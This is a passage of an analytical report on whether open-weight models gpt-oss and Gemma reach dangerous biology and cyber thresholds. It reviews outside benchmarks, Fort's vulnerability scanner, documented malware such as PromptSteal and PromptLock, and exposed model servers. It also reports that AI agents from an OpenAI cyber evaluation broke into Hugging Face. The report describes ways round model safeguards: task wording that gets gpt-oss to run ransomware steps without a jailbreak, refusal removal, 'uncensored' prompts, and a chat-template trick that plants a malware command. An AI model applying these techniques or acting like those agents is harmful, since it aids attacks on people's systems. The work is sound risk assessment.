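No outsider appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's worst-case procedure in biology or chemistry. SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned model come closest, but SecureBio ran them with OpenAI, before release, on OpenAI's copy of the model. Neither Google nor anyone else has run such a test on Gemma 4, and the chemistry work on Gemma 2 27B is not equivalent. Outside tests so far are consistent with OpenAI's claim about the default model but barely test its claim about fine-tuning.

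Researchers could repeat the procedure. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a version of that closed OpenAI model without safeguards. The version without safeguards set a new high score on one of the DNA-design tasks, which the version intended for release refused to do. Those tests required OpenAI's cooperation, but researchers can modify gpt-oss or Gemma without anyone's permission.

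For a full repeat, a laboratory with suitable security would have to take an uncensored copy of gpt-oss-120b or Gemma 4 31B, give it a browser and train it on biology, including the kind of material OpenAI filtered out. It would need to publish only the scores. These would be easy to interpret on SecureBio's public dashboard, which already compares models under identical conditions.

A trial with people would be more convincing. It could reuse Hong and colleagues' tasks but give participants a modified gpt-oss-120b or Gemma 4 31B instead of closed models. The organisers should decide in advance how much improvement would count, as Gupta and colleagues did, because OpenAI's published criteria for High don't specify an amount.

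A standard calculation suggests that the trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, if 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks again. Easier tasks, or a measure based on intermediate steps, would reduce that number. Results that ruled out a doubling would support OpenAI's fine-tuning claim far better than any test score does. If novices with the modified model did several times better, it would be hard to maintain that gpt-oss-120b is below OpenAI's High threshold.

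## Outside tests of cyber capability

Researchers can test hacking skill more safely than skill in weapons biology because they can use practice targets on their own machines, so outsiders have published more about cyber, at least for gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models are good at recognising flaws in code they are shown, but much weaker at completing an attack. Gemma 4 has received far less attention. The public evidence on its offensive ability seems to come mainly from a few questions a security company asked the 31B model.

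### Scores on standard challenges

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published cyber scores for gpt-oss in December 2025 as part of an evaluation of the Chinese open model Kimi K2 Thinking. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit serious known flaws in web applications.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
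|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5% | 36.0% |

gpt-oss had the highest Cybench score of the open models and even edged past Claude Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, which is closer to real attacks, it was more than 24 points behind Opus 4, and Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken it within about three months of its release.

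CAISI lists the model as "gpt-oss", without a size, and refers readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the method. Models can also inflate a Cybench score by looking up published solutions online. CAISI found three instances of this for GPT-5 and one for o3, too few to change the scores much, but gpt-oss was not among the models it listed.

Meta measured a much lower Cybench score for gpt-oss-120b. It gave the unmodified model a command line and Python, allowed ten 15-minute attempts at each practical challenge, and counted a challenge as passed if any attempt succeeded.

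| Test | Task | gpt-oss-120b | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve CTF challenges from past competitions | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Hack The Box | Take over a practice machine | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Native code exploitation | Attack a compiled program, usually to run code on a remote system | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 61.4% | 70.5% |

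The Hack The Box result is the most informative because Meta gave the models so much help. Meta told them which kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to take, and when a model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it try the next one. gpt-oss-120b still completed only 41.9% of the steps on average, compared with 54.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model. In the native-code test, the models lost track during long sequences, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and couldn't devise techniques beyond the well-documented ones.

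The two Cybench scores, 49.5% and 27.5%, come from the same set of challenges, and the lower one is the best of ten attempts. Part of the gap may be due to what Meta calls "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy for a challenge without carrying it out. Meta's tool format may also have suited the model poorly, or CAISI may have allowed more time. Nobody has published the runs needed to distinguish these causes. Such runs could follow the approach of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes varied settings such as the prompt and the available tools on Cybench, though with two unnamed models.

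### One flaw, from recognition to attack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. The best-known example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. FreeBSD copied part of an incoming network message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the machine.

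In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap models on the same flaw. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. He gave gpt-oss-20b only the faulty function and told it that the function's input came from the network and that the length of the data came from the message itself. The model had a single reply and no tools. It identified the overflow, worked out how much room was left in the block and rated the flaw critical. All eight models in the test found the flaw. The gpt-oss models can't have memorised the announcement, because OpenAI had released their weights eight months earlier.

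Fort then told the models which of FreeBSD's defences would not apply and asked how an attacker could exploit the flaw. gpt-oss-20b produced a reasonable outline but invented some of the system functions it relied on. The full attack was too large for the space the flaw offered, so Fort next asked how an attacker could get around this. No model came up with Mythos's solution, but some suggested alternatives, which Fort didn't test.

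After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the function. Fort checked, and it did so in all three runs. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed the original test. gpt-oss-20b did better than that because it explained the fault correctly, but a user couldn't have relied on its verdict. Across six models, 12 of 18 verdicts on the repaired code were false alarms, which a commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took as a sign of "terrible specificity".

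The same commenter objected that finding a flaw in an isolated function is nothing like finding it in a million lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also stresses how much context the small models received.

Fort responded with a simple scanner in *System Over Model* (2026). The scanner has a model write a short briefing on each file, search the file for bugs, and re-examine every suspected bug in several rounds, using text searches of the rest of the code. gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in two out of three runs when given the whole 1,653-line file that contained it, and did not report that flaw in the repaired file.

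| What the model had to do | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the flaw in the isolated function | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Recognise that the repaired function was safe | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Find the flaw in the whole file, using the scanner | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Not report the flaw in the repaired file, using the scanner | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
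| Find flaws across the whole FreeBSD kernel | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Build and run a working attack | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Fort used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the scanner's own checks. He and his colleagues used coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real. One was a memory flaw about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. When Fort ran the gpt-oss models on the file containing that flaw, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three runs and gpt-oss-120b in all four.

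Fort argues that the result for one file carries over to any directory containing it, because the scanner treats each file separately. This is right about detection, so gpt-oss could probably have flagged the same flaw in a full scan, but it leaves out false alarms. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 files would produce 350 false alarms, and three runs on one repaired file are far too few to estimate such a rate. The scoring of those runs also counted only reports of the original flaw, so other false alarms in that file would not have affected the score.

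The results also depend on which flaw is tested. AISLE had earlier found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of them, and Fort reports detailed results for the one it detected most reliably. Both gpt-oss models found that flaw in two of three runs.

Results on other code were inconsistent. With some hints in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b almost completely explained a subtle 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, while gpt-oss-20b missed it and Gemma 4 31B explained only part of it. But on a short Java exercise that looks vulnerable and isn't, only gpt-oss-20b was right.

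AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, because it builds such systems. Its marketing page, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, uses the gpt-oss results to promote its product. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it benefits if Mythos looks exceptional. It says it can't yet disclose over 99% of the flaws Mythos found because they are still unpatched. Fort published his transcripts, so others can check them. He says his first set of results is an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

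### Between finding a flaw and using it

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues tested whether small open models could reproduce known bugs, a step between recognising a flaw and exploiting it. They gave each model a program's source code and a plain description of the bug. The model had to produce an input that crashed the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. The ten tasks came from CyberGym, a large collection of real vulnerabilities, and each model had up to two hours per run and no internet access.

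The models tested were all from the Qwen family, not gpt-oss or Gemma, and had 4 to 35 billion parameters, a range that includes the sizes of the larger Gemma 4 models. Each model succeeded in 12 to 21 of 30 runs. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and correctly explained what was wrong. The failures occurred because the model couldn't turn its explanation into an input that worked. Causing a crash is also well short of taking control of a machine.

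*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, by Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its models started with limited access to a Linux machine and had to gain full control, and their main difficulty was finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. CyberGym describes the bug in advance, so the hard part is using it. On a badly configured Linux machine, the attacker has to find the mistake, but using it may take only a few commands. An attacker on a real network would face both difficulties repeatedly.

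### Do better scaffolds change OpenAI's finding?

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and organises its work. Before release, Wallace and colleagues found that neither their simple scaffolds nor further training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 raised gpt-oss's CTF scores by more than four percentage points.

Research on other models has since found much larger effects. Probst and colleagues raised two small models from 8% to 67% on their Linux tasks with better scaffolding and some guidance. The techniques that helped most made the model reflect on its own work. gpt-oss would probably gain less, because it is already a reasoning model and is newer and much larger than those two models.

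A larger computing budget can also raise scores. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer open model, on 39 Cybench challenges. It solved 76.1% with up to $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with up to $2.10. As in Meta's test, the model had only a command line and Python, but when its working memory filled up, the scaffold condensed the earlier work so the model could continue.

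It is uncertain whether gpt-oss would make good use of a larger budget. Wallace and colleagues found that it often gave up too soon, and Meta saw negligible additional success after 15 minutes. But both used simple scaffolds, and current scaffolds are built for longer tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained specially for cyber, used the commercial coding agent Claude Code with no fixed turn limit and up to four hours per task. No comparable run of gpt-oss appears to be public.

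The strongest evidence from gpt-oss itself is Fort's scanner, which stopped gpt-oss-20b from raising false alarms about the repaired FreeBSD flaw. Scanning code is a different task from solving CTF challenges, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, but it does limit how far the figure generalises. The search is also cheap, with Fort reporting a cost of less than $100 for two full kernel scans and all his model comparisons.

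Specialised training is harder to assess. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to attack simulated networks, and it performed nearly as well as much larger commercial models on penetration-testing tasks. The best-documented attempt to specialise gpt-oss for attacks is still OpenAI's own, which improved the model's cyber capability little. There seems to be no equivalent for Gemma 4.

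### Does any result reach High?

Wallace and colleagues quote a general definition of High, "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". They add that a good score on CTF challenges and cyber ranges wouldn't guarantee that a model was High. By that reasoning, the scores CAISI reported for gpt-oss, 49.5% on Cybench and 42.2% on CVE-Bench, can't show that it is High. Scores on CVE-Bench have risen since the original study, in which the best agent solved at most 13% according to García-Carrasco and colleagues, but both benchmarks measure isolated tasks.

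Meta's own policy describes two cyber scenarios. The first is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. The second is automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. gpt-oss-120b was a long way from the first in Meta's test, where it couldn't take over a single practice machine even when given the intermediate answers.

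AISLE's results bear on the second scenario and are the best outside evidence against a reassuring reading of OpenAI's claim. A skilled person could scan open-source code with gpt-oss and turn the best finds into attacks. But the model would help only with discovery, and people would still have to sort the findings and exploit them. This may help an expert considerably, but none of the tests measured how much faster or more successful the expert would be. Defenders can run the same scan, as AISLE did.

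Fort's questions are too few to judge Gemma 4 against Google's cyber threshold. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests Gemma 4 31B and 26B-A4B, but on a defensive skill, writing the rules that security teams use to detect intrusions. It finds that a limit on the number of turns lowered some open models' scores, which recovered once the limit was relaxed. A low score for a Gemma model under a tight limit would therefore be weak evidence that the model was incapable.

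### The missing range test

CAISI and its British counterpart have run the right kind of test on another open model, Kimi K3, by placing it in a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. CAISI also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on developing working exploits, which AISLE's tests did not cover.

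An institute could put gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B through both tests. It would need to remove the models' refusals, train them further on real past vulnerabilities, use a current scaffold, and allow hours instead of minutes for each attempt. Running the unmodified models and a simple scaffold on the same network would show how much each change contributed. Some runs should include a rough plan of attack, because OpenAI's two documents contradict each other on whether such hints let any model complete a range.

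If the modified gpt-oss-120b still got stuck in the first few steps, OpenAI's cyber finding would have held up under a much harder test than OpenAI's own. If it regularly completed the network without hints, it would be very hard to defend the claim that fine-tuning leaves the model below High. To test code scanning, the institute could hide a known number of flaws in a large codebase, run gpt-oss over all of it, and publish the model's false alarms along with the flaws it found.

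## Documented misuse

No public report appears to trace a completed crime or state attack to gpt-oss or any Gemma model. The best-known case involving either family, the PromptLock ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, turned out to be a university research project. However, attackers have used other open models, and anyone on the internet can reach badly secured computers that run Gemma 2.

### Attacks that investigators have confirmed

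Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers for the company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from that November, lists five malicious programs with new AI features, four of which use a language model while they run:

| Program | Model | What the model does | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (open) | Writes commands that collect documents | Used in real operations |
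| QuietVault | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Searches for passwords and other secrets | Used in real operations |
| PromptFlux | Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | Rewrites the malware to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b (open) | Writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

Google's list doesn't name PromptLock's model. That identification comes from the security company ESET (2025), which analysed samples of the program.

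The PromptSteal malware is the clearest confirmed case of a state using an open-weight model. Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, which used it against Ukraine. Google says it found the malware in June 2025, while Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) credits the Ukrainian government with discovering it in July. Either way, the attacks began before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

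The malware was disguised as an image generator. It sent requests in the background to a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access tokens, and ran whatever commands came back. Investigators could identify the exact model because the malware contained the model's name and the prompts.

APT28 used Qwen to generate commands for simple tasks, such as listing a computer's hardware and copying Office and PDF files into one folder. A competent hacker could have written those commands in advance, so Qwen probably added little to what APT28 could already do. The case shows that a state will use a moderately capable open model in a real operation. gpt-oss-20b could almost certainly have done the same job, since it did something similar in PromptLock.

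### PromptLock, from discovery to correction

On 27 August 2025, three weeks after the release of gpt-oss, ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used AI to write its own code. (Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.) The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. They contained written instructions for gpt-oss-20b instead of finished attack code, and the model turned the instructions into short scripts.

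ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start and had not seen it in any attack, but its announcement also described the threat as "very real". Some coverage went further. The web address of CyberInsider's article includes the words "discovered in the wild", although the article itself reports that PromptLock might be an experiment never meant for malicious use.

Researchers from a New York University study then contacted ESET, which wrote in an update dated 3 September that their prototype closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, claims PromptLock as NYU's work in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the research team had uploaded the sample.

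ESET correctly reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its scripts. The correction concerned who had made PromptLock and why. There was no criminal, victim or ransom, so the case is not evidence of an attack. A file on VirusTotal shows that somebody has built something, but showing an attack takes further evidence, such as an infected computer.

Not every later list reflects the correction. Google's November 2025 entry calls PromptLock a proof of concept but doesn't mention the university, so anyone using that list to count AI malware would include a research project. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the case better in its database of AI incidents. Its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), names the university and records no actual harm.

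#### What the prototype could do

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested the prototype with both gpt-oss models. They used a Windows PC, a company server and a small industrial controller, and prepared ten sets of files for each. Every set contained ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or password lists, among a few hundred ordinary ones. When a task needed code, the model wrote a script, read the log of its run, and tried again if the script had failed.

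| Step | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the sensitive files (average share found) | 63% | 69% |
| Extract their contents | 93% | 23% |
| Send files to the attacker (PC) | 50% | 70% |
| Encrypt files (server) | 80% | 90% |
| Destroy files (controller) | 90% | 100% |
| Write a personalised ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the step succeeded, except in the first row. Raz and colleagues also report success rates of 70% and 97% for identifying the files, defining success as finding all ten. Those rates contradict the averages in the first row, so the lower figures are safer to use.

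The researchers worded each task to look legitimate and never showed the model the whole plan. They used no jailbreak. gpt-oss-120b still often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files, which explains its 23%. The smaller model refused less often.

Raz and colleagues describe an attack that needs no human operator once it starts. But people had already done much of the difficult work by writing the sequence of steps and including in the encryption prompt an outline of the code for a cipher, chosen partly because small models could implement it. If the model's upload script failed, ordinary code in the program took over. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, and they left out gaining extra privileges, evading security software, spreading to other machines and collecting payment.

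The model ran on a separate server with two data-centre graphics processors, not on the victims' machines, which had 4 to 8 GB of memory, too little for gpt-oss-20b. An attacker would have to supply such a server or find somebody else's.

Criminals already have ransomware that encrypts files reliably. According to Raz and colleagues, their version is harder for antivirus software to recognise because its code differs on every run, and its user needs no experience of writing malware. Both advantages would help a small-time criminal, but the researchers didn't test whether a beginner could get the program onto anyone's computer.

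### Exposed servers

Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet without a password. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint survey with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, found 175,108 computers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

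Gemma 2 was the third most common model family on these computers, after Llama and Qwen2. At least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers could see only some of the prompts, and SentinelOne doesn't link those 201 computers to Gemma in particular.

The total overstates how many computers a criminal could rely on, because more than a third appeared only once and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Still, nearly half of all the computers advertised the ability to use tools, so someone who took one over might be able to run code or reach other systems as well as generate text.

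The survey measured exposure, and SentinelOne doesn't report catching anyone using Gemma for a crime. Later accounts made stronger claims. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reported for Reuters that criminals "can easily commandeer" the computers, and listed "potentially illicit use cases", including hacking, scams, harassment and child sexual abuse material. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) then states that Gemma and Llama models "are being exploited by hackers" for such crimes. The OECD database, which recorded PromptLock accurately, here presents possible misuse as actual misuse.

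There is better evidence that attackers look for exposed servers. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig watched somebody use one to power an automated hacking tool (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could reconstruct how it worked. The tool identified software on a target, matched that software to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and looked for passwords.

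The tool requested at least seven models by name. The open models on Clark's list are mistral:7b, deepseek-r1:8b, qwen3.5:4b and a copy of Llama-3.3-70B with its refusals removed. The others are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the targets were private practice machines. Clark says the tool's purpose is unclear and might be legitimate, but that taking someone else's computing power is illegal either way.

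Symantec, another security company, recorded a more openly criminal case using a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), from October, the attackers sent the decoy a complete set of instructions for the model to scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The instructions also described about 74 tools, including ready-made attacks on common web software.

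The decoy had no working model behind it, so nothing carried out those instructions. The episode is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but it provides no evidence of how gpt-oss or Gemma would have responded. The ready-made attacks still matter because gpt-oss-120b, which struggled to develop attacks by itself in outside tests, might do considerably better if it only had to choose among attacks written by someone else.

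### Claims that nobody has traced to a model

Advertisements on criminal forums are weak evidence of which model a service uses. Sellers often claim to have their own AI. One toolkit, Xanthorox, is advertised as private and self-hosted, which might suggest an uncensored open model. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found services of this kind rely on jailbroken commercial models.

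OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware campaigns and also asked about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. These questions show an interest in DeepSeek, but they don't establish that the attackers went on to use it.

Even a victim with expert staff may not be able to tell which model was used in an attack. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wrote that it didn't know whether they ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI then confirmed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible. METR found in August that the agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. If they had been running on a private copy of gpt-oss, OpenAI would have had no records to check.

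Some harm from open models does not depend on the models' capabilities. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, five of which contained malware. In the main campaign, attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file. They then altered the file's chat template, the text that formats each conversation, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program.

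The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and a download doesn't prove that a computer was infected. An attacker could hide malware this way in a copy of almost any model, however weak. The risk is to people who download modified models, including anyone looking for an uncensored one.

### Ordinary harm

Most of the uses on the Reuters list, such as scams and harassment, can seriously harm individuals without coming near a capability threshold, since much of this harm requires only fluent text. For instance, the abuse stories that journalists got from a modified Gemma 3 fall outside Google's biological and cyber thresholds.

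Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models, after a complaint that the model had defamed someone. Inventing an accusation is a failure of accuracy and does not require a dangerous capability. The withdrawal affected only the copy that Google hosted.

Fraud is harder to separate from the severe harms, because a phishing message can be the first step of a serious intrusion. But writing convincing phishing emails wouldn't be enough for a model to reach either company's cyber threshold. The model would have to add substantially to what attackers can achieve, for example by carrying out the intrusion that follows.

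### Does any case reach a threshold?

None of these cases meets the description of High or of a Critical Capability Level (CCL). No public case appears to involve someone using gpt-oss or Gemma to work on a biological or chemical weapon.

In cyber, PromptLock is the misuse of gpt-oss that comes closest to OpenAI's High threshold, but it is still far below it. The model wrote short scripts for a plan that people had designed, on computers the attacker was assumed to control already. The advanced attackers who most concern Wallace and colleagues would gain little from that. The prototype is consistent with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is below High, but supports it only slightly, because its designers were trying to show that the idea worked, not to find the model's limits.

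The exposed servers don't directly show whether Gemma has reached Google's cyber CCL. Criminals could save money by using somebody else's copy of Gemma 2, but the survey didn't measure whether the model would make them better at cyberattacks. The survey also ended before Google released Gemma 4.

The Symantec case could become more worrying if gpt-oss or Gemma 4 were found running a similar system in real attacks. Investigators would need to know what the model contributed. If it mostly launched ready-made attacks at poorly secured targets, the result might be a lot of ordinary crime. If it worked out how to get through well-defended networks itself, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's fine-tuning claim, or evidence that Gemma 4 had reached Google's cyber CCL.

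### The comparison with closed models

Far more misuse has been publicly documented for closed models than for open ones, largely because the developers of closed models can read the traffic. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals developing malware, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network and a content farm linked to Russia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude to run an extortion campaign and to develop ransomware, and that North Koreans had used it to get remote jobs under false identities. Google once learned the address and encryption key of an Iranian group's control server because the hackers had pasted a script containing both into Gemini, which helped Google disrupt their campaign. Google's later reports describe attackers using AI more,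 and by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) refers to use on an "industrial" scale. That report draws on Gemini, on Google's own research and on investigations of break-ins. Someone running Gemma at home would leave no trace in Gemini, and would show up in the other two sources only if investigators recovered the malware or found the server. The longer list of cases for closed models therefore can't show that criminals prefer them, or that gpt-oss and Gemma are less useful for crime.

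## What the lack of a known catastrophe can show

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to gpt-oss or Gemma. How strongly this suggests that the models are below their thresholds depends on how likely a traceable catastrophe would have been if they were above them. In biology it would have been very unlikely, so the lack of a known catastrophe is almost no evidence there, though it is somewhat stronger evidence in cyber.

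The argument from silence runs as follows:

1. If a model were above the threshold, somebody would probably have used it to cause severe harm by now.
2. Investigators would probably have noticed the harm and traced it to the model.
3. They have traced no such harm to it.
4. The model is therefore probably below the threshold.

The third premise is true as far as the public record shows, and the form of the argument is sound. Stephens (2011) disputes the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. If a claim makes some piece of evidence more likely, failing to find that evidence lowers the probability of the claim. But the drop can be tiny, and its size depends on the first two premises.

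Crossing either company's threshold doesn't mean a catastrophe will follow, which weakens the first premise. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about meaningful help to novices. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of making a working pathogen from 1% to 5%. That is meaningful help, but if one novice tried each year, there would still be a 93% chance that none would succeed in 16 months.

Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for biology depends on additional *expected* harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Expected harm can be very large even if nothing happens in most years. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who gave gpt-oss-120b a 25% chance of counting as High in hindsight, gives an example in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay he wrote before gpt-oss was released. He estimates that open models able to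 help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

Greenblatt puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" and the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million. If nearly all the expected deaths came from pandemics of that size, 100,000 deaths a year would imply an annual chance of about 1 in 300. At either rate, more than 99% of 16-month periods would pass without such a pandemic. Someone who holds Greenblatt's view should therefore have expected no such pandemic so far, whether or not gpt-oss is above the threshold.

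### How often people try

The best guide to the number of would-be attackers is a University of Maryland database of CBRN plots and attacks by people outside governments. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that the database holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Of these, 28 used a biological agent, less than one a year. All of the biological cases since 2011 have used a toxin, a poison such as ricin that can't spread from person to person.

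Other counts are similar. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports about one biological crime and one act of bioterrorism a year, with other estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5. Many of these incidents were hoaxes or threats. Of the 42 acts of bioterrorism it cites, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, killing five people.

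Chemical attacks are much more common, making up 83.5% of the attacks in the Maryland database, or nearly seven a year. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) calls them the most successful form of CBRN terrorism in terms of casualties. But *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds that incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020–2021. The lack of a known chemical catastrophe is therefore somewhat better evidence than the lack of a known one involving pathogens, but there are still few attempts in which a model could have made a difference.

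According to Binder, the attackers generally have little chemical or biological skill. They are the kind of people a High model would help. But the counts suggest very few of them attempt anything as hard as making a pathogen.

All these figures predate gpt-oss, and a model that made attacks easier might encourage more people to try. Greenblatt worries that a few well-publicised early cases could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. The historical rate is therefore a starting point, and it could be too low if an open model is above the threshold.

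### Putting numbers on the argument

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is below the threshold after a period of silence, meaning a period with no traced case:

P(below | silence) = P(below) × P(silence | below) ÷ [P(below) × P(silence | below) + P(above) × P(silence | above)]

The numbers in the two examples below are illustrative. Both examples start with 90% confidence, based on test results, that the model is below the threshold. Both also assume that a below-threshold model would certainly cause no known catastrophe, which slightly favours the argument.

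For biology, suppose that:

- somebody makes a serious attempt with a pathogen once every two years, which is more often than the Maryland database records since 2011;
- one in ten of these attackers relies on gpt-oss;
- an above-threshold gpt-oss turns one in five of those attempts into a visible attack;
- investigators trace half of those attacks to the model.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or a 0.5% chance of a traced attack each year. Over 16 months, roughly the time from the release of gpt-oss to the end of 2026, the chance is about 0.67%. An above-threshold model would therefore produce silence 99.33% of the time, almost as reliably as a safe one:

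0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9933) = 0.9006

Sixteen months of silence raise confidence from 90% to about 90.1%.

For cyber, suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody would by now have used an above-threshold gpt-oss for a severe attack, and a 75% chance that investigators would have traced such an attack to the model. A visible case would then exist in 60% of the worlds in which the model is above the threshold, and the other 40% would be silent:

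0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.957

Confidence rises from 90% to about 95.7%, which more than halves the remaining doubt. The table shows each example with one assumption changed. In biology, the yearly chance of a traced attack is ten times higher. In cyber, investigators trace a quarter of severe attacks to the model instead of three-quarters.

| Example | Chance of a traced case by now if the model is above the threshold | Confidence after silence |
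|---|---|---|
| Biology, 0.5% a year | 0.67% | 90.1% |
| Biology, 5% a year | 6.6% | 90.6% |
| Cyber, three-quarters traced | 60% | 95.7% |
| Cyber, one-quarter traced | 20% | 91.8% |

The biology result barely changes even when the rate is ten times higher. The cyber result depends heavily on how often investigators can identify the model. If they rarely can, the lack of a known cyber catastrophe is far less reassuring.

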